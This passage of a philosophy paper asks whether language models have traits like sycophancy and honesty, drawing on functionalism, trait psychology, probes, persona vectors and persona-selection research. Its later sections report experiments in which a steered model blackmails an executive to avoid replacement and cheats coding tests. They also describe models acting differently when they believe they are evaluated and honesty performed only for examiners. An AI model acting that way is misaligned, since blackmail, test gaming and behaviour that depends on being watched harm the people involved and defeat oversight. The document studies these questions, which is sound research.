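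This brings functionalism close to behaviourism, the view it was meant to replace. Block says in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists and behaviourists need not be far apart in spirit. A Ramsey sentence mentions only inputs, outputs and causal relations, so functionalists, like behaviourists, promise to define mental words without using other mental words.

Functionalism still differs from behaviourism in three ways, all of which Lewis had named in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*. First, functionalists believe that the states are real and have effects, while Lewis regarded a pure disposition as a fiction, a shorthand for regularities in behaviour. Second, they can define states in terms of one another without showing that the cross-references could be eliminated one by one. Third, they define a state by its typical causes and effects, so it can occur without them in exceptional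 cases, such as total paralysis.

For the sycophancy definition, the main remaining claim is that the model contains separate states corresponding to *u* and *a*. A dispositionalist who counts cognitive dispositions has already accepted most of this, but a strict behaviourist has not. The claim matters because it is false of Block's lookup-table machine, which runs a single search and has no separate states corresponding to *u* and *a*.

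The allowance for exceptions seems to help with model C, which is honest only because it believes that every conversation is a test. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis allows for a determined deceiver who would act, whatever happened, as if his mental states were other than they are. He still has those states because they typically have their usual effects in creatures of his kind. For people, the obvious kind is the human species, but C's kind might be all language models, models of the same design, or only copies of C. If it contains only copies of C, the wish to deceive never leads to deception in any member of the kind, and it is unclear what makes it a wish to deceive. A functionalist would have to identify it by its effects on C's other states, such as plans to deceive that C forms and then sets aside.

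### The same dispute in personality psychology

Psychologists have argued about nearly the same question and, unlike most philosophers, applied it to traits. In the early 1980s, David Buss and Kenneth Craik proposed that a trait is a summary of acts. On their account, calling Mary arrogant means that over some period she performed many arrogant acts compared with other people. They asked volunteers to list acts that fit a trait word and rate how typical each was. The summary can help predict Mary's behaviour if she goes on as before, but it does not explain why she acted as she did.

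Gordon Allport had taken the opposite view in 1937. He thought a trait was a real structure in the nervous system that leads a person to treat many different situations as equivalent and respond to them in equivalent ways. For a sycophantic model, these situations might be a proud remark, a political slogan in a user's profile and an irritated reply. All three show what the user would like to hear, and they affect the answer in the same way. Allport's idea resembles realizer functionalism, which philosophers named decades later.

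A difficulty for both sides is that people are less consistent than trait words suggest. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that how someone behaves in one situation is usually a weak guide to how they will behave in another. He and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people are consistent in their if-then patterns, meaning how they respond to each kind of situation. With Jack Wright, they had studied children at a summer camp and recorded how each reacted to several kinds of situation, including teasing by another child and a warning from an adult. Two children could be about equally aggressive overall, one mostly when warned by adults and the other mostly when approached by other children, and these profiles were fairly stable over the summer. In a 1995 paper, Mischel and Shoda explained the profiles by a network of expectations, goals, feelings and ways of interpreting events. The situation activates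 part of the network, and the lasting feature of the person is how its parts are connected.

Their work suggests that average scores for AI models can mislead. Suppose two models each give a sycophantic answer in 20% of test conversations. One flatters people who share their creative work but keeps its correct answers when someone objects, while the other is blunt about creative work but abandons correct answers at the first objection. Their average scores are the same, but a user or developer would need to know how they differ.

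In studies William Fleeson published in 2001, people reported several times a day how they had been acting. A typical person acted in both introverted and extraverted ways within a couple of weeks, yet each person's average was very stable from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with a characteristic centre and spread. In 2015, he and Eranda Jayawickreme added an explanatory half to the theory, consisting of the goals, beliefs and interpretations that produce the distribution. On this account, a complete trait includes both the distribution and its causes.

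This is a sensible research programme because it requires psychologists to study both halves, but it does less to settle the philosophical question. One person may be outgoing because they enjoy company, and another because their job selling insurance requires it. If their distributions match, they share a trait by the descriptive half of Fleeson's theory but not by the explanatory half, so somebody still has to decide whether they share one.

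### Whether language models have the surrounding states

The definition of sycophancy refers to a model's own assessment and its estimate of the user's opinion, both of which are much like beliefs. If language models have nothing like beliefs, they can't be sycophantic in this sense. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and come from a process that selected it for the purpose.

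Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They didn't give the model the rules or show it a board, but probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to encode a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. In another test, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did just as well on those games.

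GPT-3, a model trained only on text, provides further evidence. Given a few examples linking names for reds to numerical colour codes, it could work out the codes for blues, so it had apparently learned how colours relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein also compare training with evolution, because training selects internal arrangements that reduce a model's errors. They report contrary evidence too. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules as well as a model of the board, which would make it look less like a reasoner.

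Beliefs and desires also require fairly stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these weaker. As supporting evidence, they cite AI agents that write software by breaking a task into parts, running tests and changing their plans when something fails. Such an agent can naturally be described as believing that a file contains a bug and wanting to fix it. But the agent's goal comes from the user's instructions, and an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last doesn't build up lasting beliefs. They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

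They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This may let us keep attributing desires, but it makes traits harder to find, because a trait has to last from one conversation to the next. The other is that the changing answers serve a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. A model that tells a socialist one thing and a libertarian another would then be lying to at least one of them, and its inconsistency would not be a reason to deny that it has beliefs.

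If this is right, sycophancy might be one of a language model's most stable traits. But someone could then explain any inconsistency as an attempt to please. The Ramsey sentence offers some protection against this, since it implies that answers should change when signs of the user's opinion change, but not when someone merely rewords the question. An answer that changes because of a stray comma is evidence only of instability.

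Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. They add that a representation would count as a belief only if it guided behaviour stably across prompts.

### Whether anything at all could play the role

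Hilary Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. He did this by grouping a system's physical states to match the states of the automaton. For example, suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If A means "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B means "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar claim around the same time, saying that the molecules in the wall behind him were probably moving in some pattern that matched the WordStar word-processing program. If they were right, defining something by its functional organisation would exclude nothing.

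David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the mapping has to cover what would happen as well as what did. A real automaton in state A would go to B whatever else was happening around it, while the rock merely happened to pass through *r*₂ after *r*₁. But a rock with a reliable clock and a dial attached could still meet the conditions for simple automata, so Chalmers also required complex states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and changing one part must have the right effect on the others.

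His requirements suit the definition of sycophancy well, because the definition has real inputs and outputs and requires *u* and *a* to be separate causes. To satisfy it, a model would have to give a different answer if something altered *u* and left *a* alone. Relabelling a rock's past cannot make the rock meet that condition. Lewis could add that a state like "*r*₁ or *r*₃" is not a cause, just as "being fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora" is not.

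A milder version of the problem affects research on language models. Given thousands of activations and enough freedom in how to combine them, a researcher can nearly always find a combination that matches "the user's opinion" in a few hundred recorded conversations. The match means little until it holds in new conversations and under deliberate changes to the activations.

### Roles that include too much or too little

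Even with an honest mapping, functionalists have to decide how much to include in the role. Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that do not have them. Functionalists had criticised behaviourism for this, and Block made the same criticism of functionalism. His example was the economy of Bolivia, which might have the right pattern of causes and effects but no mind.

The definition of sycophancy faces the same objection. A video service's software could estimate how accurate each video is and, separately, what each viewer would like to hear, then recommend what the viewer would like when the two conflict. It would have states that play the roles of *s*, *u* and *a*, but few people would call it sycophantic. One could exclude it by requiring that *a* be a belief and that the output be an assertion. Whether language models are sycophantic would then depend on the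 unsettled evidence about their beliefs and desires.

Adding more detail to the role leads to the opposite fault, the chauvinism that Block illustrated with his Martians. If the role includes blushing, or hoping for a promotion, it rules out language models by stipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychofunctionalists are untroubled by this objection and think it right to reserve our mental terms for creatures whose psychology resembles ours.

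A broad definition is less of a problem for sycophancy than for pain. Crediting Bolivia's economy with pain would mean that somebody might be suffering, whereas calling a video recommendation system sycophantic implies very little. But a broad definition supports few predictions. Knowing that the recommendation system fits it gives no reason to expect the system to praise bad poetry. If the definition also covered how a model treats its own mistakes, third parties and users who ask for bluntness, an observer could infer much more from a few cases, and a researcher would have more to look for inside the model.

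## What counts as finding a trait inside a model

The last section defined sycophancy as a lasting state that pulls a model's answer from its own assessment towards what the user hopes to hear. Researchers who look for such a state can collect five kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can tell from the model's activations whether a reply is sycophantic.
2. The probe's reading rises and falls with sycophancy in situations that the researchers did not use to build it.
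3. Changing the state that the probe reads changes how sycophantic the replies are.
4. When nobody interferes, signs of the user's opinion bring about the state, and the state brings about the flattery.
5. The state affects the model's other states as the definition requires. For example, it leaves the model's own assessment of a draft as it was.

A probe for sycophancy may detect only compliments, just as a direction for honesty may partly track text length. The evidence that the probe detects sycophancy is more convincing if it also gives a high reading when a model abandons a correct arithmetic answer because the user objects. But the model may never use what the probe detects, a possibility the Othello experiment allowed for.

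If researchers add an internal state to a model and it starts flattering people, they have shown that the state can cause flattery, but not that it normally does. Similarly, alcohol makes many people more candid, but most candid people are sober. The researchers also need to see the state arise from its usual causes, and to see the flattery stop when they remove the state. Even then, they would need evidence about the model's own assessment to tell sycophancy from gullibility.

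### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, work out what such evidence should look like for belief. They are looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag in deciding what to write. Standard ways of measuring human belief, such as offering bets, fail with a system that can't collect its winnings, so the two philosophers look inside the model instead. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

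- Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, what the probe reads as true should mostly be true.
- Coherence: the readings should be roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to output.

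None of these criteria is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes only for accuracy, on statements such as "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not found truth. Coherence alone is also not enough, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are just as consistent as truth. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in real models, where the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

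Researchers could test whether a model uses a representation by pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and seeing whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. Holism again makes this difficult, because a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, and the researchers may not know its aims.

The use requirement applies to traits almost unchanged, and steering experiments test it. Uniformity matters more for traits than for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since a model could track the truth piecemeal and still in some sense have beliefs. But a trait is supposed to explain behaviour across situations, so a state that produces only flattery about poems is at most part of sycophancy.

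The coherence requirement for beliefs applies in part to traits. Traits have no equivalent of the rule that someone who believes "A and B" should believe A, but a measurement of sycophancy should not change when someone rewords the question. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time, but traits must be.

Accuracy doesn't carry over to traits such as honesty and sycophancy, because they are not about anything and so cannot be true or false. But a model's representation of sycophancy can be accurate, as when it correctly identifies a courtier in a novel as a flatterer. A probe might well detect this kind of representation, which would show only that the model has the concept of sycophancy.

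### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits. Researchers build each one from a written description of the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chen's team studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), but also extracted vectors for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

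The method is a careful version of the difference of means. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe its steps:

1. Write contrasting instructions, some telling the model to show the trait and others telling it to show the opposite.
2. Put questions to the model under these instructions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Combining 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction gives 100 replies.
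3. Have a second model score each reply from 0 to 100, both for the trait and for coherence, and discard replies that score too low on either.
4. Take the difference of means between the two sets of remaining replies at one layer.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues could use the vectors to predict how further training on a narrow task would change a model's personality. Adding the vector for evil caused malicious behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour.

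In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) measured how well steering works for 53 traits in two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. At full strength, steering raised the scores for general traits, including sycophancy, by an average of 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. For nine traits that matter in carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or ethical, the average gains were only about 4 points in Qwen and 2 in gpt-oss.

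Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 for it without steering and gained no more than 10 points with steering. In Qwen, 24 traits were natural, steering could amplify 28, and one fitted neither group. Trustworthiness was natural in both models. Its small gain from steering is poor evidence that it has no internal cause, because a model that already scores 90 can gain only 10 more points. They only added steering vectors, and subtracting the trustworthiness vector would better test whether the model's usual trustworthiness depends on that direction.

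Having a direction for a trait is also different from having the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors began to appear within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. Models at this stage can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who in one case meant to cause harm. Vectors from these texts could still steer the finished assistant.

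So a model has a direction for evil long before any character training, and a well-behaved assistant still has one. Being evil must involve something more, such as where the model's activations usually lie along that direction, or how easily different situations move them along it. These would be the internal counterparts of a person's average behaviour and if-then patterns.

The trait a vector captures depends on the description researchers start from. The description of sycophancy in *Steering at the Source* mentions praise, agreement and telling users what they want to hear, but not the model's private assessment of their work. A vector built from it could produce gullibility as easily as sycophancy. Researchers could check by steering a model while it discusses a draft, then turning the steering off and asking it to list the draft's faults.

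A vector that controls a trait also may not be the trait's own direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. On average, these worked 68% as well as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in a Gemma model and 98% as well in a Qwen model, though they pointed in quite different directions from it. The paper notes that the role vectors and the sycophancy vector might still act through the same mechanism. The problem is general, because Venkatesh and Kurapath have proved a non-identifiability result for steering vectors, which means that different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour.

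Steering can also change how a model talks more than what it does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered models with vectors for traits such as altruism and forgiveness as they played strategic games, and found that what the models said could diverge from how they played. If a vector makes a model talk generously but the model still keeps the money, the vector has not made it altruistic.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

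The most detailed study of such internal causes concerns emotions, which are passing states rather than traits. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main ways activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

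The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to words. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more, the reading for "terrified" was higher for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for one of 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same.

The readings also predicted preferences. The researchers offered the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and ranked the activities by its choices. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rank low (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model with 35 of the vectors while it read about half of the activities. The better a vector had predicted preferences, the more steering with it changed them (a correlation of 0.85).

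Two further experiments tested misconduct. In the first, an AI assistant at a fictional company learned that it faced replacement and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model here because the final one was too aware of being in a test to attempt blackmail. In the second, the model had to write code that added up a list impossibly fast, and could pass the tests by cheating with a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. The table gives results at a steering strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer.

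| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

In one example, steering the model towards desperation led it to cheat, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. Someone reading only the transcript would therefore have missed information in the activations about why it cheated.

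Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. Without steering, the model politely doubted a user who claimed to paint the future. When steered towards "loving", it praised the user's extraordinary intuition.

Sofroniew and colleagues also have evidence about what causes the model's behaviour without steering. In an unsteered transcript, the reading for "desperate" rose as the model's code kept failing, and prompts that led to more blackmail produced higher readings. Steering away from desperation eliminated blackmail, which suggests that the unsteered model's blackmail partly depended on desperation. But subtracting a fixed amount of a vector may also create an opposite state, and adding calm eliminated blackmail too.

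Steering experiments give some evidence of how one internal state affects others. Mild steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The stronger anger had apparently disrupted the planning that blackmail requires.

The researchers did not find an emotion that stays active throughout a conversation. The readings followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next stretch of text, and the same vectors applied to the assistant, the user and fictional characters. The researchers trained another probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or discussed something else. Its accuracy on five kinds of held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. In ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional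 content, so the researchers doubted that it had detected a lasting emotional state.

The finding closest to a trait was that training the model as an assistant raised its readings for "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. One would expect a change in temperament to cause this kind of shift across many situations, even if no single emotion lasts.

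### What has the trait

If the same vectors apply to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, it is unclear what has the trait when a trait vector affects the assistant's replies. An agent that exists for only one conversation would not last long enough to have a trait. Beckmann and Butlin's work suggests that the trait belongs to a persona, a word they reserve for characters stable enough to recur across conversations.

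They defend three hypotheses about how models produce personas:

- A single direction can change behaviour in almost every context. When developers train a model to write insecure code, for example, it may also start naming Hitler as an ideal dinner guest. Beckmann and Butlin argue that lessons in coding could not have taught it this, so they must have switched on ways of responding that it already had.
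- These directions form a space with few dimensions. Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions as each of 275 characters. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters, though another needed 19. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like the helpful assistant to figures such as ghosts and demons.
- The space contains separate regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. The helpful assistant is the best-supported example. Others may be an evil persona and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious and emerges in some long conversations.

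Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for separate regions partial. If such regions exist, there are two ways to count minds. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds in succession. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that generate behaviour whenever a given persona is active, so the same assistant is present in every conversation where the model adopts the assistant persona. The model-persona view suits traits better because these mechanisms last as long as the traits do.

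Its main difficulty is that separate conversations share no memories and may contain contradictory beliefs if two users tell the assistant different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that these conversations are branches from one starting point, and that different experiences explain their different beliefs, just as they explain why a person's beliefs change over time. The instance-persona view faces the opposite problem, because Aura can draw on everything the assistant processed earlier in the conversation. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head, also kept his memories, and people usually regard him as the same man before and after the accident. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a continuing body matters less for software, but they accept that the shared memory does count against the view.

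They also ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts. They took a conversation in which a Qwen model had become Aura and edited only the stored results of its earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with the edit and ten times without. It always called itself a language model with the edit and a "ghost in the machine" without it. A persona can therefore last because the model retrieves it from earlier text, even if it doesn't stay active throughout. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that emotions may last in the same way.

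Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that even if researchers can turn sycophancy up or down wherever it occurs, this does not make the occurrences part of one mind or show where one mind ends and another begins. Two kinds of case support the argument. A human parodist, or another company's model, could reproduce Claude's character without being Claude, and one continuing conversation could lose the character it began with. Loi adds that Chen and colleagues were not trying to count minds, so the argument is not a criticism of their work.

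Beckmann and Butlin have a good answer to the parodist, because they identify a mind by the mechanisms in a particular model, and a parodist has different mechanisms. Supporters of the instance-persona view would also deny that the same mind continues when a conversation changes character. But both answers require something in addition to character, such as being the same model, and Loi argues that a theory of identity would have to do this.

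Researchers can investigate a model's traits without first deciding whether its conversations involve one mind or thousands. Many things can share a trait, so researchers could establish that the model's assistant is honest in every conversation under either view.

Loi proposes a way to test whether a direction controls a character or only a style. Researchers would first remove Claude's name and favourite phrases from unfamiliar replies and ask people to rate how typical of Claude each reply is. They would then check whether some pattern of activations predicts the ratings better than vocabulary or length does, and use that pattern to steer the model. If it controls character, steering should change what the model treats as important and how it handles disagreement. If the effect disappears in technical explanations or short answers, the direction controls only presentation. The same test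 would suit a sycophancy vector.

### Whether character needs more than causes

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Sofroniew and colleagues found internal states that affect behaviour, but denies that such states amount to character. Zare argues that the emotion study gives strong evidence for only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, use. Even then, it shows use only in a weak sense, because the experiments did not show the coordinated effects on attention, memory and readiness to act that emotions have. Another condition, accuracy, has no direct counterpart for emotions. The closest is whether an emotion suits the situation, and Zare takes the standard for this from Aristotle, who defines virtue as a stable disposition to feel and act in the right way, at the right times and towards the right objects.

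Zare thinks that a system needs three further things before it can have such dispositions:

- Regulatory embodiment: something like a battery level must matter to the system's continued operation and shape what it does. Otherwise nothing is at stake for the system itself.
- Continuity over time: past events must change how the system evaluates and acts. A log that it can look up is not enough.
- An integrated self-model: the system must keep track of its own history and commitments across contexts, so that its values are more than instructions that another prompt could replace.

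A functionalist may object to the first requirement. If an emotion is whatever plays a certain role, a written description of a low battery could play that role as well as an actual low battery. Zare replies that the medium does not matter. A model can ignore a sentence about its battery, or a later sentence can contradict it, but a flat battery stops the machine. A system that works only with text could meet the requirement if it had a limit of this kind, such as a quota of actions that really runs out.

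A better reply is that Zare's requirements suit some traits and not others. Zare defines character as a stable organization of dispositions related to emotion, so embodiment is a natural requirement for courage, which involves fear. It is much less obvious that a system needs a body to be honest or sycophantic. Continuity of memory also seems unnecessary for these traits. Someone with severe amnesia can remain honest, and a model's fixed weights can give it the same tendencies in every conversation. Zare could answer that the person with amnesia became honest through their own history. But training is also a history, and how a model acquired a trait is a separate question from whether it has one.

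Zare also cites persona vectors as evidence that a persona is a setting that others can adjust, not a commitment that maintains itself. Successful steering doesn't show this, since drugs and brain injuries can change human character too. It matters more whether a model returns to its usual character once the steering stops.

Zare proposes to test this by pushing a model's activations away from their usual state for some time, then stopping and checking whether the model recovers in contexts that don't repeat its original instructions. Researchers would run the same test on a second system that behaves identically in evaluations for a different reason, such as a prompt telling it to. If both recover equally well, the test fails to distinguish them. If only the first recovers, its behaviour has a more durable cause. That cause need not be a virtue, because a malicious disposition could recover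 just as reliably.

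## Internalized traits and performed ones

A model that goes back to being honest once researchers stop steering it has a durable cause of honest behaviour, but someone could still call its honesty a performance. Saying that a model merely performs a trait can mean any of four things:

- The behaviour stops when the model takes itself to be unobserved.
- The behaviour serves some further goal, such as avoiding retraining.
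- What the model says conflicts with what it internally represents as true.
- The behaviour belongs to one persona among the many that the model can take on.

A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents about itself, in which it added type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Its behaviour depended on observation, but it had no evident further goal and said nothing that it took to be false. Model C, which believes that every conversation is a test, is the reverse case, since its honesty serves a further goal but never stops.

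A conflict between a model's answer and what it internally represents as true is not a reliable general sign that the model is performing a trait. A sycophantic model that praises a bad poem contradicts its own assessment, but it isn't pretending to be sycophantic. On the functionalist definition given earlier, the gap between assessment and answer is part of what makes the model sycophantic, though it would also count against calling the model honest.

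A model's usual assistant persona might be honest whether or not anyone is watching, and have no ulterior aim or hidden disagreement, even though the same model would play a swindler if a novelist asked it to. Whether the persona's honesty is a performance depends on what a persona is.

An internalized trait, as the term is used here, has an internal cause that operates whether or not the model believes it is being watched or playing a part. Performed compliance is trait-like behaviour that depends on the model representing a test, an audience or a part to play. C's honesty never lapses, but it is performed compliance by this definition because it depends on what C believes about its audience. The assistant's honesty is harder to classify because people disagree about whether being the assistant is playing a part.

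### Role-play all the way down

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing everything a chatbot does as role-play, so that we can use everyday psychological words without attributing to language models human characteristics that they lack. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without concluding that the actor made the same mistake. Similarly, if someone instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, and the true values are encoded in its weights, we can say that it is playing a dishonest dealer and attribute the dishonesty to that character.

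The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor who plays the Joker also has a character of their own, and on this account a language model has none. The model begins with many possible characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new word rules some of them out, much as a character takes shape in improvised theatre. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) repeats that a model does not play a single, well-defined character fixed at the start of the conversation. All of the model's traits are therefore performed, in the sense that they belong to one persona among many, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model is honest "underneath".

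In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) read the 2023 paper as denying that models have mental states of their own, but they note that Shanahan has since allowed that some systems built on language models may be best interpreted as having them. They also find that researchers use "role-play" for different claims. Some mean that a model only predicts text, others that it contains representations of characters or that it intends to follow an instruction to write fiction. These claims lead to different predictions. If a model deceives only because it takes itself to be writing fiction, a clear request for honesty should stop it, but a model that plays a dishonest character might ignore the request. Someone who doesn't specify which claim they mean can explain both honesty and dishonesty as role-play, by supposing that the model is playing an honest character in one case and a liar in the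 other.

### Persona selection and emergent misalignment

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting a speech or a story requires some understanding of the person behind it. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

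On this proposal, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This could explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also name Hitler as a dinner guest. People who sabotage code are more likely than others to be malicious, so the training favours a malicious Assistant. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, this is called emergent misalignment.

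To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 2% to its being malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer hides a security hole in their code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure program, the weights are 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for conscientious and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 for malicious, so by Bayes's rule the probability of malice rises from 2% to about 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have written it, and the probability would have stayed near 2%. Training does not literally apply Bayes's rule, but as this reasoning predicts, researchers have found that models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts ask for it. Researchers call this technique inoculation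 prompting.

The same reasoning suggests why character training might produce performed compliance. If every training example for honesty looks like a test, an honest character and a character who is careful around examiners would give the same replies, so the examples would not favour one over the other.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from models' internal features. Features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in ordinary human writing produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers add them to its activations. The Assistant's traits therefore seem to draw on what the model learned about people. Some of the Assistant's apparent secrets may come from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover,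 and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded it.

It is an open question whether anything besides the Assistant persona has aims. On one view, the language model is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. On another, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. The Assistant's honesty would serve a further goal on the first view but not on the second. Showing that a model has an Assistant persona, or that the persona is honest, does not settle which view is right.

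### Playing a character and realizing it

David Chalmers rejects the description of the Assistant as a role. In an online debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote, "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". A model realizes a character if it has the character's mental states, or at least states that an interpreter would treat as such. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls these quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and ascribes them to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation. Many quasi-agents would then share a trait that lasts from one conversation to the next.

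According to Berger and Dung, Chalmers connects the difference between playing a character and realizing it to how persistent, or "sticky", the character is. If a model never drops a character, calling its behaviour role-play does not help predict what it will do, so an interpretationist should say that the model realizes the character.

Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, objected with a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born and the model writes Kennedy's reply. It would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy, but it seems to produce his reply in much the same way as the Assistant's. Stickiness partly answers this objection, because this Kennedy disappears when the transcript ends, while the Assistant returns by default. But stickiness comes in degrees. Berger and Dung cite work by Lu and colleagues in which models stayed in the assistant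 persona while coding or helping with writing, but tended to drift in philosophical or emotional conversations. Nobody has said how far a model can drift and still realize a character.

Realization is easier to accept for traits than for life stories. If a company ran a model as Kennedy for years, it would still sound strange to say the model believed it was born in 1917. Calling the model witty would sound much less strange, because being reliably witty in conversation is most of what wit is. *Fictionalism about Personas* still opposes realization, arguing that nobody has explained how training would give a model the persona's mental states. On its view, personas are fictional characters that models generate, and psychological words apply to them as they do to characters in novels. A fictionalist can use "honest" to predict a model's replies without believing that anything in the model is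 honest.

A performance that never ends is easy for an interpretationist to classify but hard for a functionalist, who defines a trait partly by its effects on other internal states. A model might represent the part of an honest assistant and always act on it. If this representation has every cause and effect that honesty has, and the model has no other aims for it to hold back, a functionalist should call it honesty, even if the model would describe it as a part it plays, because any state that fills the functional role of honesty counts as honesty.

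Suppose the model does have other aims, but the part it is playing always overrides them. As with C's wish to deceive, a functionalist can identify these aims only by their effects on the model's other states. If they have no such effects, there is no functional reason to say that they exist. The case is harder if they have a few faint effects and would take over only in circumstances that never arise. Lewis's method defines states by their typical effects, but it gives no rule for how many of those effects a state can lose before it stops being an aim.

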